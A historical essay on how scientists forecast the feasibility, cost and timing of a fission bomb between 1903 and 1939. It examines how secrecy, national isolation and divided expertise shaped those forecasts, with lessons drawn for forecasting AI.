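# How secrecy and divided expertise distorted forecasts of the atomic bomb, and what this means for forecasting AI

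## What had to be known to forecast a fission bomb

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. In December 1938 scientists discovered that such nuclei could split, and on 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first bomb in New Mexico. In the six and a half years between, scientists, engineers, officials and soldiers in at least six countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) had to judge whether a bomb was possible, what it would cost and when somebody might have one. Their answers differed enormously, with estimates of the uranium needed for one bomb ranging from a pound or two to more than forty tons.

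Forecasts of the bomb differed partly because nobody had measured the relevant physical quantities, and partly because of secrecy, national borders, and specialists who didn't use or trust each other's results. How much each of these contributed matters for forecasting artificial intelligence today, because a few organisations again keep much of the evidence to themselves. Understanding where the nuclear forecasts diverged takes a little physics.

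### The physics

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's. It releases energy and neutrons (uncharged particles found in nuclei), and a single incoming neutron can trigger it. According to the physicist Shoji Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026), one fission releases nearly a hundred million times as much energy as burning one molecule of paper.

Fission is useless if it happens one nucleus at a time. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on a ratio that physicists call *k*, the number of new neutrons for each neutron present before. If 100 neutrons give rise to 105, *k* is 1.05, and after a hundred rounds the population has grown about 130-fold. If they give rise to 99, the population shrinks by almost two thirds over the same number of rounds. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,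 the official history that the US government released in August 1945, states that the success of the whole uranium project depended on getting *k* above 1 in a practical system. In the autumn of 1941 Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter in the field, reported a *k* of about 0.87 for his arrangement of uranium and graphite in New York. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better layout would raise the figure, but nobody could say for certain that it would pass 1.

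Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, varieties of one element that differ in weight. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. About one part in 140 is uranium-235, which can. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so separating them is extremely laborious. Plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, avoids this difficulty because it is a different element, so chemists can extract it. Uranium-235 and plutonium are the two fissile materials in this history, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs.

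A reactor sustains a chain reaction at a controlled rate. It uses a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons cause more fissions in uranium. At first, reactors seemed useful for generating power and doing scientific research. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that all five great powers with atomic programmes started reactor work before they knew that a reactor would also make bomb material. A forecaster who had never heard of plutonium could therefore have seen no connection between a reactor programme and weapons.

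A bomb, unlike a reactor, has to run on fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal may blow itself apart before much of it has reacted. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a US Department of Energy history, the crucial unknown in March 1940 was whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Testing this would have justified separating the isotope, but the test required enriched samples of uranium-235, and there weren't any.

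Forecasters also had to know the critical mass, the least fissile material that sustains a chain reaction. A smaller lump loses too many neutrons through its surface. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, estimated a pound or two. Perrin's figure was probably for natural uranium, though Ord treats both estimates as being for uranium-235. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the bombs physicists imagined in 1939 were tons of natural uranium, and that nobody had seriously considered isolating much uranium-235. On Weart's account, most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the switch to uranium-235, and only part of it from better calculation.

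### From December 1938 to August 1945

The main dates come from the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*, and the January 1942 entry comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Timeline*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find barium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Frisch interpret this as fission. |
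| January 1939 | Hahn and Strassmann publish. Laboratories in Europe and America confirm fission. |
| March–April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find that each fission releases two or three neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction possible. Both publish. |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler publish a theory showing that only uranium-235 fissions easily. |
| October 1939 | President Roosevelt sets up an advisory committee on uranium. |
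| March–April 1940 | Frisch and Peierls alert the British government to the possibility of a uranium-235 bomb. |
| January–February 1941 | Scientists at Berkeley discover plutonium. |
| July 1941 | A British committee recommends a large bomb project. |
| September–October 1941 | American scientists, encouraged by the British, urge the same. Roosevelt commits funds. |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb. |
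| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's group in Chicago runs the first reactor. |
| 1943 | British scientists join the American project. Germany's stays small for lack of resources. |
| 1944 | Uranium-235 production begins in Tennessee. Large plutonium reactors go up in Washington State. |
| 16 July 1945 | First test, in New Mexico. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | A uranium-235 bomb destroys Hiroshima; a plutonium bomb destroys Nagasaki. |
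| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders. |

### Possible, makeable, and by when

People who asked in 1940 whether there would be an atomic bomb were usually asking three questions. Was a bomb possible in principle? Could an industrial effort make one? Who would have one, and by when? Answers to the first two are feasibility forecasts, judgments about whether something can be built at all, or at a bearable cost. An answer about dates is a timeline forecast.

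It was easy to confuse whether a bomb was possible with how much it would cost, even within a single sentence. In 1939 Bohr said that building one could "never be done unless you turn the United States into one huge factory", which begins as a claim of impossibility but ends as a cost estimate. (Ord puts the American programme's peak spending at about 0.4 percent of GDP.) The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was more careful. In a January 1939 letter to the financier Lewis Strauss, reproduced by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he wrote that fission might make nuclear power possible but that the investment would probably be too high to be worthwhile. He listed bombs separately, as something the discovery might unfortunately also lead to.

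By November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was treating the conditions for success, the destructive effect, the time required and the cost under separate headings. The committee thought it "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be" that enough uranium-235, brought together quickly, would explode. It could estimate the time "only very roughly", at three or four years, and described its cost figures as rough too. An official who asked only whether the scientists thought the bomb would work would have learned the first of these judgments but not the others.

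Whether industry could do it depended partly on how many ways there were to do it. Ord lays out the prerequisites as a logical tree in which some items are all necessary and others are alternatives, and the two fissile materials are alternatives. Suppose, to invent some odds, that each route had an even chance and that they failed independently. Then at least one would work 75 percent of the time, and a forecaster who knew of only one route would have stopped at 50. (The real benefit was smaller than that, since both routes needed uranium, money and political backing.)

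When a bomb would be ready depended on decisions that no physicist controlled. The Academy committee's estimate of three or four years was conditional on the country putting "all possible effort" into the job. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. By spring 1942, according to Gosling in a passage quoted in the K-25 History Center's *Historical Events*, the project had gone from "too little money and no deadlines" to a clear goal and too little time. The project took six and a half years if counted from the discovery of fission, but under three if counted from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge.

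### Why the cost estimates ranged so widely

The effort needed to build a bomb is roughly the amount of material it requires multiplied by the effort of producing each unit of that material. In the early years both numbers were very uncertain, and their product was even more uncertain.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks a bomb needs between 1 and 100 kilograms of material, with a best guess of 10. Each kilogram will cost between 1 million and 100 million dollars, with a best guess of 10 million. The best guess for the bomb's cost is then 100 million dollars, but the range runs from 1 million to 10 billion. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, because the two estimates each span a factor of 100 and are multiplied together.

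Those extremes somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because both quantities would have to fall at the same end of their ranges. Suppose that the forecaster is 90 percent sure of each range, that the uncertainty is symmetrical in multiples (ten times more is as likely as ten times less), and that the two quantities are independent. Each range then extends a factor of 10 either way from its best guess, and the range for their product extends a factor of 10 to the power √2, or about 26. That leaves a 90 percent range of roughly 4 million to 2.6 billion dollars, which is still too wide to be useful to a finance minister.

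If the forecaster learns that a bomb needs exactly 10 kilograms, the cost range narrows to between $10 million and $1 billion. An engineer who knows the price per kilogram but not the amount also faces a hundredfold range. Only someone who knows both numbers can work out the cost, so a rule that keeps the physicist and the engineer from talking makes the forecast much less precise. Errors can also cancel. A forecaster who guesses 1 kilogram at $100 million per kilogram gets exactly the right total if the bomb actually needs 10 kilograms at $10 million per kilogram, so it's worth scoring the estimates of material and effort separately wherever the records allow.

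The Academy committee estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. This fiftyfold range existed chiefly because experimenters had not precisely measured how readily the isotope captures fast neutrons. Estimates of the cost of a separation plant producing a kilogram a day ran to tens of millions of dollars, at a time when, according to *The Smyth Report*, the technological problems were "almost completely unsolved."

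### What stood between forecasters and the evidence

Self-censorship is when scientists voluntarily withhold results from publication. Szilard tried to organise it in early 1939 and failed, but Weart recounts that by the summer of 1940 American physicists were vetting each other's fission papers without government participation. Classification is when a government legally restricts information to cleared people. It reached the American uranium work in June 1940, when the government's uranium committee came under a new defence research body with military-style security rules.

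Compartmentalization limits even cleared people to the classified information their own jobs require. The Manhattan Project's regulations imposed this limit on employees, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. An insider (a forecaster with access to a project's private information) might therefore know little more than an outsider (a forecaster without it) about other parts of the project.

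A national silo is a country's research community cut off from results obtained abroad. A disciplinary boundary stops one field from using or trusting what another knows, even without secrecy. When Hahn and Strassmann found barium where it seemed impossible, they told Meitner, a physicist, that "as chemists" they had to accept it.

According to Weart's list of the bomb's "secrets", physicists had published the facts that neutrons split uranium, that fission releases two or three more neutrons, and that uranium-235 is the isotope responsible. They had not published the conclusions that a reactor would work given a suitable moderator, that graphite was suitable, that reactors could make plutonium, or that one could isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. So an outsider in late 1940 had decent evidence that a bomb might be possible in principle, but very little evidence about whether anyone could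 make one. Even published findings could go unnoticed. Soviet physicists did publish their finding that graphite was a good moderator, in a prominent American journal in 1940, but Ord finds no sign that it registered with the countries that would have benefited.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast means establishing what the forecaster claimed, what he or she could have known, and what happened.

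What a forecast claims is often unclear. In his August 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Albert Einstein called large-scale nuclear power probable and bombs "conceivable", according to Gosling's summary. "Conceivable" would have been just as accurate if no bomb had ever been built. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which most readers put the probability of a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20 and 80 percent. A forecast's conditions are also part of its claim. If a scientist says that a bomb will take four years at full effort, and the government makes no effort, the absence of a bomb after four years is not evidence for or against the forecast.

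In spring 1939, Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris thought a bomb was unlikely to be built for many years, if ever. The first one exploded six years later. Weart nonetheless calls the French "entirely correct" about bombs as physicists then conceived them. This seems right about the physics but a bit generous about the forecast. "If ever" also covers designs that nobody had thought of yet, and the team should have left more room for those.

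Judging forecasts by their outcomes also takes care, especially when the forecaster gave odds. Hiroshima does not refute someone who put the chance of a bomb at 10 percent, since things with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. It is still evidence, and favours a rival who said 60 percent by six to one. But testing whether a person's 10 percent forecasts are reliable takes dozens of them on separate questions, and the fission bomb supplies a single outcome that everybody was forecasting at once. The reasons people gave at the time, and the evidence they had, are therefore more informative than a tally of who turned out right.

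## Physicists on atomic energy before fission was discovered, 1903–1938

Physicists had been arguing about atomic energy for more than thirty years when Hahn and Strassmann found the barium that revealed fission. They argued in lectures, textbooks and newspapers, and almost nothing important was secret, so their forecasts show how far experts could go wrong even when the evidence was published. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens collected four decades of these forecasts in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), from the first years of radioactivity to 1939.

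### Plenty of energy and no way to release it

The argument over atomic energy began with radium, which gives off energy year after year without visibly running down, so its atoms must hold far more energy than any fuel does. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. Ernest Rutherford, who had studied radioactivity with Soddy in Montreal, joked that year that the right detonator might send a wave of disintegration through all matter. He was more careful in his 1904 textbook, where he wrote that if anyone ever learned to control the rate at which radioactive elements decay, a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy.

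In April 1914 Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that attempts to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed, and that controlling it did not "at present seem at all promising". Soddy considered the same failures in a 1915 lecture and said that people did "not yet" know how to release the energy. The two men agreed on the facts but differed on how much to expect from future discoveries.

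Soddy had also noticed that a detonator would have to make the break-up of one atom set off others. In lectures published in 1904, he pointed out that each bit of a chemical explosive sets off its neighbours when it goes off, but that the break-up of one radioactive atom did not lead to another. He was describing a chain reaction, but only to explain how radioactivity differed. In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, Soddy (1912) reasoned that heavy elements generally hold more internal energy than light ones, which is right for elements heavier than iron.

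By the 1920s physicists could use Einstein's relation between mass and energy to calculate the energy from small differences in atomic weight. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that humanity would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. His timeline was almost impossible to prove wrong, but his forecast that atomic energy could be controlled was definite and correct. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected eventual success. In 1924 he predicted that it would come after travel to the moon, but it came about a quarter of a century before.

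Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, thought the idea was a "hobgoblin" that Soddy had raised. He wrote in 1930 that the creator had "put some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He also argued from measurements of atomic weights, which showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by disintegrating. Those elements make up less than 1 percent of matter. Badash and colleagues reply that 1 percent of the minable crust is still a great deal of material. Millikan also ignored fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had proposed in 1920 as the stars' source of energy.

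In a 1922 letter, Rutherford gave a different reason for not worrying. He thought that if atomic disintegration on a large scale were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". This is a fair argument against reactions that start by themselves in ordinary rock, but it doesn't apply to materials that people have deliberately purified and arranged.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

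In 1932 Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, the Cavendish, produced two results that made atomic power seem close. James Chadwick identified the neutron. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that fired protons, the positively charged particles in nuclei, at lithium, splitting its atoms into pairs of helium nuclei. Newspapers promised the end of manual labour. This irritated Rutherford, who answered them at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933.

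People still cite Rutherford's answer as a classic expert blunder, but newspapers reported it differently. In the *New York Times*, he said it was moonshine to think of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the London *Times*, as quoted by the site Today in Science History, he said that anyone who "expects a source of power from transformation of these atoms" was talking moonshine, with no mention of present knowledge. Two days later, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

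The New York version is a true statement about 1933, while the London version is a forecast that proved false. Rutherford probably believed both. The 1968 edition of Szilard's *Reminiscences* quotes A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford, which reports him as saying that commercially valuable control of atomic energy was something "we are not likely ever to be able" to achieve.

He reasoned from the energy used and the energy released, and gave the figures in a lecture in January 1936. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electron volts (a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hits a nucleus. If each proton carries 1 million electron volts, the machine uses 100 trillion electron volts for each nucleus it splits, about 6 million times the energy released. Several American scientists, including the Columbia physicist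 Isidor Rabi, told the Associated Press in 1933 that they agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of ultimate success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was right that the misses were the problem, but a six-million-fold improvement just to break even would be hard to achieve through better aim, because nuclei and protons are both positively charged and repel each other.

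The sceptics' calculations were correct for any process in which the experimenter has to supply the energy for every projectile. They don't hold for a chain reaction, which produces its own projectiles, so the experimenter supplies energy only to start it and the energy supplied per reaction falls towards zero. Neutrons also have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Rutherford and those who agreed with him had correctly calculated the energy required by the processes they knew, but then treated the result as a forecast for unknown ones.

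Rutherford came close to seeing this. In the same 1936 lecture he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, since Fermi's group in Rome had found slow ones extraordinarily effective at transforming nuclei. He said physicists still lacked a way to make large numbers of slow neutrons without using much energy. This was a much better forecast than the moonshine remark, because he told his audience which discovery ought to change their minds. He may have been more open to the possibility of atomic energy in private all along. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, to say that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this was intuition or idle chatter.

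A Pittsburgh newspaper reported Einstein's opinion of December 1934 under the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein", which gives little basis for scoring his forecast. A year later Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had just won a Nobel Prize with his wife Irène for making elements artificially radioactive, predicted that scientists would learn to produce explosive transformations, "veritable chemical chain reactions". He offered no mechanism and argued from the pace of past progress.

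In January 1936 Bohr also argued from the progress of research, but drew the opposite conclusion: "the more our knowledge of nuclear reactions advances the remoter this goal seems". He had considered impacts violent enough to explode a whole nucleus, and thought them far beyond any available means. Fission was discovered less than three years later. As late as January 1939, the month in which Hahn and Strassmann published their results, a US government report included the view of H. C. Dickinson, a section chief at the National Bureau of Standards, that atomic energy was "possible, but unattainable practically".

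### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard was in London in September 1933 when he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. He recalled thinking about it on a walk and realizing, as he crossed Southampton Row, that if neutrons could split an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of that element would sustain a chain reaction. He already had a picture of the consequences from H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. Wells probably got the idea from Soddy's writing on radium, according to a review published the same year, Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914).

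Szilard proposed a chain reaction to Rutherford and, as he told his friend Edward Teller, "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". According to Badash and colleagues, the scheme he proposed there did not use neutrons. Helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. All these particles are charged, and nearly all of them miss. Rutherford's figure was one hit in 100 million. With two helium nuclei from each hit, *k* would have been at most about 0.00000002, and it had to reach 1. Rutherford was right to reject the scheme. Badash and colleagues suggest that the rebuff may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, but that conflicts with his own memory of having thought of them on the street.

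The neutron version won no more support. Szilard mentioned it to the London physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, and Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for a search through all the elements. Szilard's basic difficulty was that he knew of no element that would work. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong.

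In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty, because in England an inventor could keep a patent secret only by giving it to the government. After Szilard explained his ideas to a research director at Woolwich, the War Office's director of artillery, J. Coombes (1935), wrote that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty accepted the patent anyway, and it stayed sealed from 1936 until 1949.

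Szilard later gave secrecy as his motive, since a working chain reaction could cause violent explosions. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian gave the researcher Katja Grace a different explanation, that Szilard hoped a secret military patent would interest British officials enough to pay for the research. Grace later wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. *New report*, MIRI's summary of the study, leaves the motive open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military.

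Keeping the patent secret probably didn't make anybody's forecast worse. Several of the physicists best placed to judge the idea of a chain reaction had heard it from Szilard himself and were unmoved. Others thought of it without him. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that if anyone found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases further neutrons, "one is all set". The wording comes from Peierls, whose recollection appeared only in 1979, so it is weak evidence on its own. John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, left firmer evidence. On 26 January 1939, the day after his team confirmed fission, he wrote in his laboratory notebook that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "a main hope" since 1932–35.

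None of them knew of a reaction that would work, and Szilard's patent didn't contain one. Wellerstein points out that Szilard's scheme relied partly on hypothetical clusters of two or four neutrons, and that no experiment supported his speculations. He thinks people who took Szilard for a crank in 1934 were perhaps reading the evidence accurately.

By the end of 1938 Szilard had lost faith too. His experiments had ruled out indium, another candidate, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on barium the next day. Five weeks later Szilard cancelled his withdrawal by telegram, when he was already worrying about how to keep the new results from Germany.

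### Four years of misread uranium

The reaction Szilard wanted had been taking place in laboratories since 1934, when Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons. They hoped that a nucleus would absorb a neutron and turn into element 93, the first element heavier than uranium. They found more than four kinds of radioactivity, each fading at its own rate. Chemical tests on one of them ruled out uranium and the elements just lighter than it, so Fermi concluded that the product was heavier than uranium.

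That conclusion also depended on physicists' belief that a neutron could knock nothing larger than a helium nucleus out of a heavy nucleus. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, identifies this belief as the main obstacle to the discovery. It implied that the product had to be close to uranium in the periodic table, so once the nearby lighter elements had been ruled out, only heavier ones remained.

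Ida Noddack, a German chemist, objected almost immediately that Fermi had not ruled out the uranium breaking into two or more large pieces. She was right. Fermi knew of her paper, but neither he nor anyone else acted on it.

Some of this looks like a failure between disciplines. Noddack published in a journal that most physicists didn't know. Pearson thinks that Szilard, who was hunting for exactly such a reaction, would have pursued her suggestion if he had seen it, and Szilard's provisional patent application of the same year did name uranium and thorium among the elements that could release energy by breaking up. In 1936 Strassmann, a chemist, claimed to have found barium in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons. His physicist colleague Meitner told him, in effect, to leave such things to physicists and put the results in the bin. (Pearson takes the story from a biography of Strassmann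 published in 1981, so the exact words are uncertain.)

But the physicists had a quantitative reason for their confidence. When they applied George Gamow's 1928 theory of radioactive decay to a neutron striking uranium, they found that an even split was less likely than the ejection of a helium nucleus by a factor of 1 followed by 453 zeros. The calculation assumed that the neutron hits one cluster of particles and leaves the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. In 1936, Bohr proposed instead that the neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. He and a colleague considered how such a nucleus might vibrate, but they pictured it as a solid bead. Meitner and her nephew Frisch pictured it as a drop of liquid, which can stretch until it breaks, but only at Christmas 1938, after Hahn had written to her about the barium.

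Chemists made the same mistake as physicists, which is evidence that the divide between the fields was not the only cause. Hahn and Strassmann, both chemists, knew of Noddack's suggestion, yet they and the physicist Meitner spent years identifying the products of uranium as new heavy elements. In Paris in 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a product that behaved like lanthanum, which has 57 protons to uranium's 92, but they first supposed that it was actinium, which has 89. Noddack's reputation also hurt her. She and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43, and Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, suggested in 1967 that this had made people wary of her.

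Noddack had found a gap in Fermi's argument in 1934, but she had no evidence that uranium split, and a successful theory implied that it couldn't. Her lack of proof is enough to explain why nobody believed her, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody checked. Known nuclear masses already implied that splitting a uranium nucleus would release an enormous amount of energy, about 200 million electron volts, which a simple detector would register as a large pulse. Frisch did the experiment within two weeks of returning to Copenhagen in January 1939, and Pearson judges that it would have been no harder in 1935. Fermi had done a similar experiment, but he wrapped his uranium in aluminium foil to block the helium nuclei it naturally emits, and the foil stopped the larger fragments too. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses and blamed their electronics.

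The boundary between fields probably helped keep anyone from testing Noddack's suggestion. Even a 1 percent chance that she was right would have justified two weeks' work, and somebody would probably have done that work if a physicist of good standing had made the same suggestion in a journal that physicists read. Savić's reminiscences also suggest this. Pearson concludes from them that if someone had reminded Savić of Noddack's paper while he was puzzling over the lanthanum, he would soon have found the answer.

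## The open debate of 1939

Bohr brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939. He meant to keep it quiet until Meitner and Frisch had published, but it slipped out at a physicists' club in Princeton on 16 January. Ten days later he and Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington, and within days laboratories in Washington, Baltimore, Berkeley and Paris had confirmed it. On 11 February the magazine *Science News Letter* told its readers to discount predictions that such experiments might blow up the world. Badash and colleagues think this was the first time anyone connected fission with explosives in print. They conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable.

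Until war began in September, physicists in different countries worked from nearly the same evidence. They still disagreed about the bomb, and secrecy explains very little of that disagreement.

### Oppenheimer changes his mind

Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut, and ran out before the barber had finished. He told Robert Oppenheimer, the theorist who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer promptly argued that fission was impossible because of the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. A few hours later, he saw the large pulses from splitting uranium on Alvarez's oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

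He may then have overcorrected. In a letter that February he speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride (uranium combined with heavy hydrogen) "might very well blow itself to hell". A cube made with natural uranium would not have exploded.

Other physicists had the same news and drew less from it. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to Frisch, Frisch reasoned that uranium ore would not still exist if fission released enough neutrons to sustain one. Rutherford had made the same flawed argument in 1922. At the California Institute of Technology, Oppenheimer told his colleagues about fission directly, so secrecy was not the obstacle, but they did not pursue it because they worked on light nuclei. At the University of Illinois, Robert Serber gave a talk on fission the evening Oppenheimer's letter arrived, and physicists there went on to study it.

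### Fermi's ten percent

Szilard wanted American physicists to stop publishing on fission, and around the beginning of February he asked Rabi to suggest this to Fermi. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and somebody could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

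The figure comes from Szilard's recollection, published in 1968, of an argument in which he took the other side. If it is accurate, it is one of the few numerical forecasts from 1939. It was for a chain reaction, not a bomb, and it depended on two uncertain steps, the release of neutrons in fission and their use to sustain the reaction. By the middle of March, Fermi's own group had shown that fission releases neutrons. If he had given that step one chance in three, the result should have raised his estimate from ten percent to thirty.

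Szilard, as Weart quotes him, said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. They disagreed about what that meant, more than about probability. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Rabi's reply supports Szilard's view, since a ten percent chance of disaster justifies considerable precautions. Fermi did act on the possibility. In March he briefed naval and army officers in Washington, after George Pegram, a Columbia dean, had written to the navy that uranium might yield a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive. Pegram added that he personally thought this unlikely. The navy was more interested in submarines that could stay submerged indefinitely, and offered the Carnegie Institution of Washington $1,500 for research.

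Szilard's forecast was bolder, though it also contained a mistake. On 31 March he wrote to Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist at Rochester, that a bomb using fast neutrons would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane. He thought a boat could probably carry one easily, and that the bomb's destructive power might go "beyond imagination". He was right about the fast neutrons and the destruction but wrong about the weight, since aeroplanes dropped both of the bombs used in 1945. The letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt in August 1939 repeated the error.

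### Bohr, the physicists and the newspapers

Bohr gave the most influential reason for doubt. In February he had worked out that slow neutrons split only the uranium-235. At Princeton that spring he discussed a bomb with John Wheeler, the Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner and others, and told them that separating enough uranium-235 was out of the question. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," Wheeler remembered him saying. Wheeler dated the conversation to 16 April in one account and to 16 March in another. If the March date is right, Bohr would not yet have seen good measurements of how many neutrons each fission releases.

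Bohr had correctly identified isotope separation as the expensive step. According to Ord, it took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. But the project employed about 0.2 percent of the American workforce at its peak, far short of a country's entire efforts. When Bohr later saw the scale of the project, he joked that he had been right.

He was much more alarming in public. At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington at the end of April, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for many miles around a laboratory. Physicists there also discussed thermal diffusion, a separation method proposed by Lars Onsager of Yale that might yield enough of the isotope to wreck New York. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a lump of uranium-235 a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but thought it very unlikely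 that anyone would ever have one. A solid metal sphere of that size would weigh more than seven tons. The physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was practical, though they all accepted that the world would not blow up.

Bohr's public and private remarks are consistent, because he thought both that uranium-235 would explode and that nobody could get enough of it. Newspaper readers probably heard mainly about the explosion. The *New York Times* headline was "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast", and the *Washington Post* described physicists debating whether their experiments would "blow up 2 miles of the landscape".

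Early press reports had been more cautious. In January the *Evening Star* in Washington, which had a reporter at the conference where Bohr and Fermi spoke, wrote that fission had "at present no significance" as a source of power. *Newsweek* repeated Einstein's old remark that splitting atoms was like shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds. Bolder stories came in March and April, after experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons. On 5 May William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across, with a crater reaching halfway to Philadelphia. He cited the physicist Arthur Compton's hope that thermal diffusion could separate the isotope.

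Laurence was closer than most physicists on whether a bomb was coming, but he greatly overestimated its power. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and destroyed one city. Thermal diffusion turned out to be useful only for the first stage of enrichment, and the Americans adopted it late in the war. C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist who edited the magazine *Discovery*, wrote in September that it "would be difficult to exaggerate" the power of such a weapon. His forecast was better reasoned than Laurence's. He didn't know whether a bomb was physically possible, but he argued that if it was, somebody would make it, because every large laboratory had the same information.

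### Perrin's forty tonnes and Flügge's explosion

Perrin, who worked with Joliot's group, published the first numerical estimate of uranium's critical mass on 1 May 1939, in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences. *A reader Inquires* (Reed, 2004) quotes the French text, which gives "une masse critique" of 40 tonnes for uranium oxide. *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, also by Reed, adds that the oxide contained natural uranium and that the figure fell to 12 tonnes with a reflecting layer. Ord gives the same amounts in American short tons (44 and 13) but mistakenly believes they were for uranium-235.

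Perrin's figure was for natural uranium oxide, but without a moderator no quantity of it will sustain a chain reaction, because uranium-238 slows and absorbs too many of the neutrons. If he had meant uranium-235, his figure would have been wrong by a factor of about a thousand. A government adviser who read Perrin would have pictured a bomb the weight of a railway locomotive, when the real possibilities were no bomb or a far smaller one made of a different material.

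Perrin's colleagues did not rule out an explosion. Nesvizhevsky and Villain record in *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)* that in early May Joliot and two members of his team, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, filed patents on electricity from a chain reaction and on a nuclear explosion. Filing a patent took little effort and allowed for the possibility that their doubts about a bomb were wrong.

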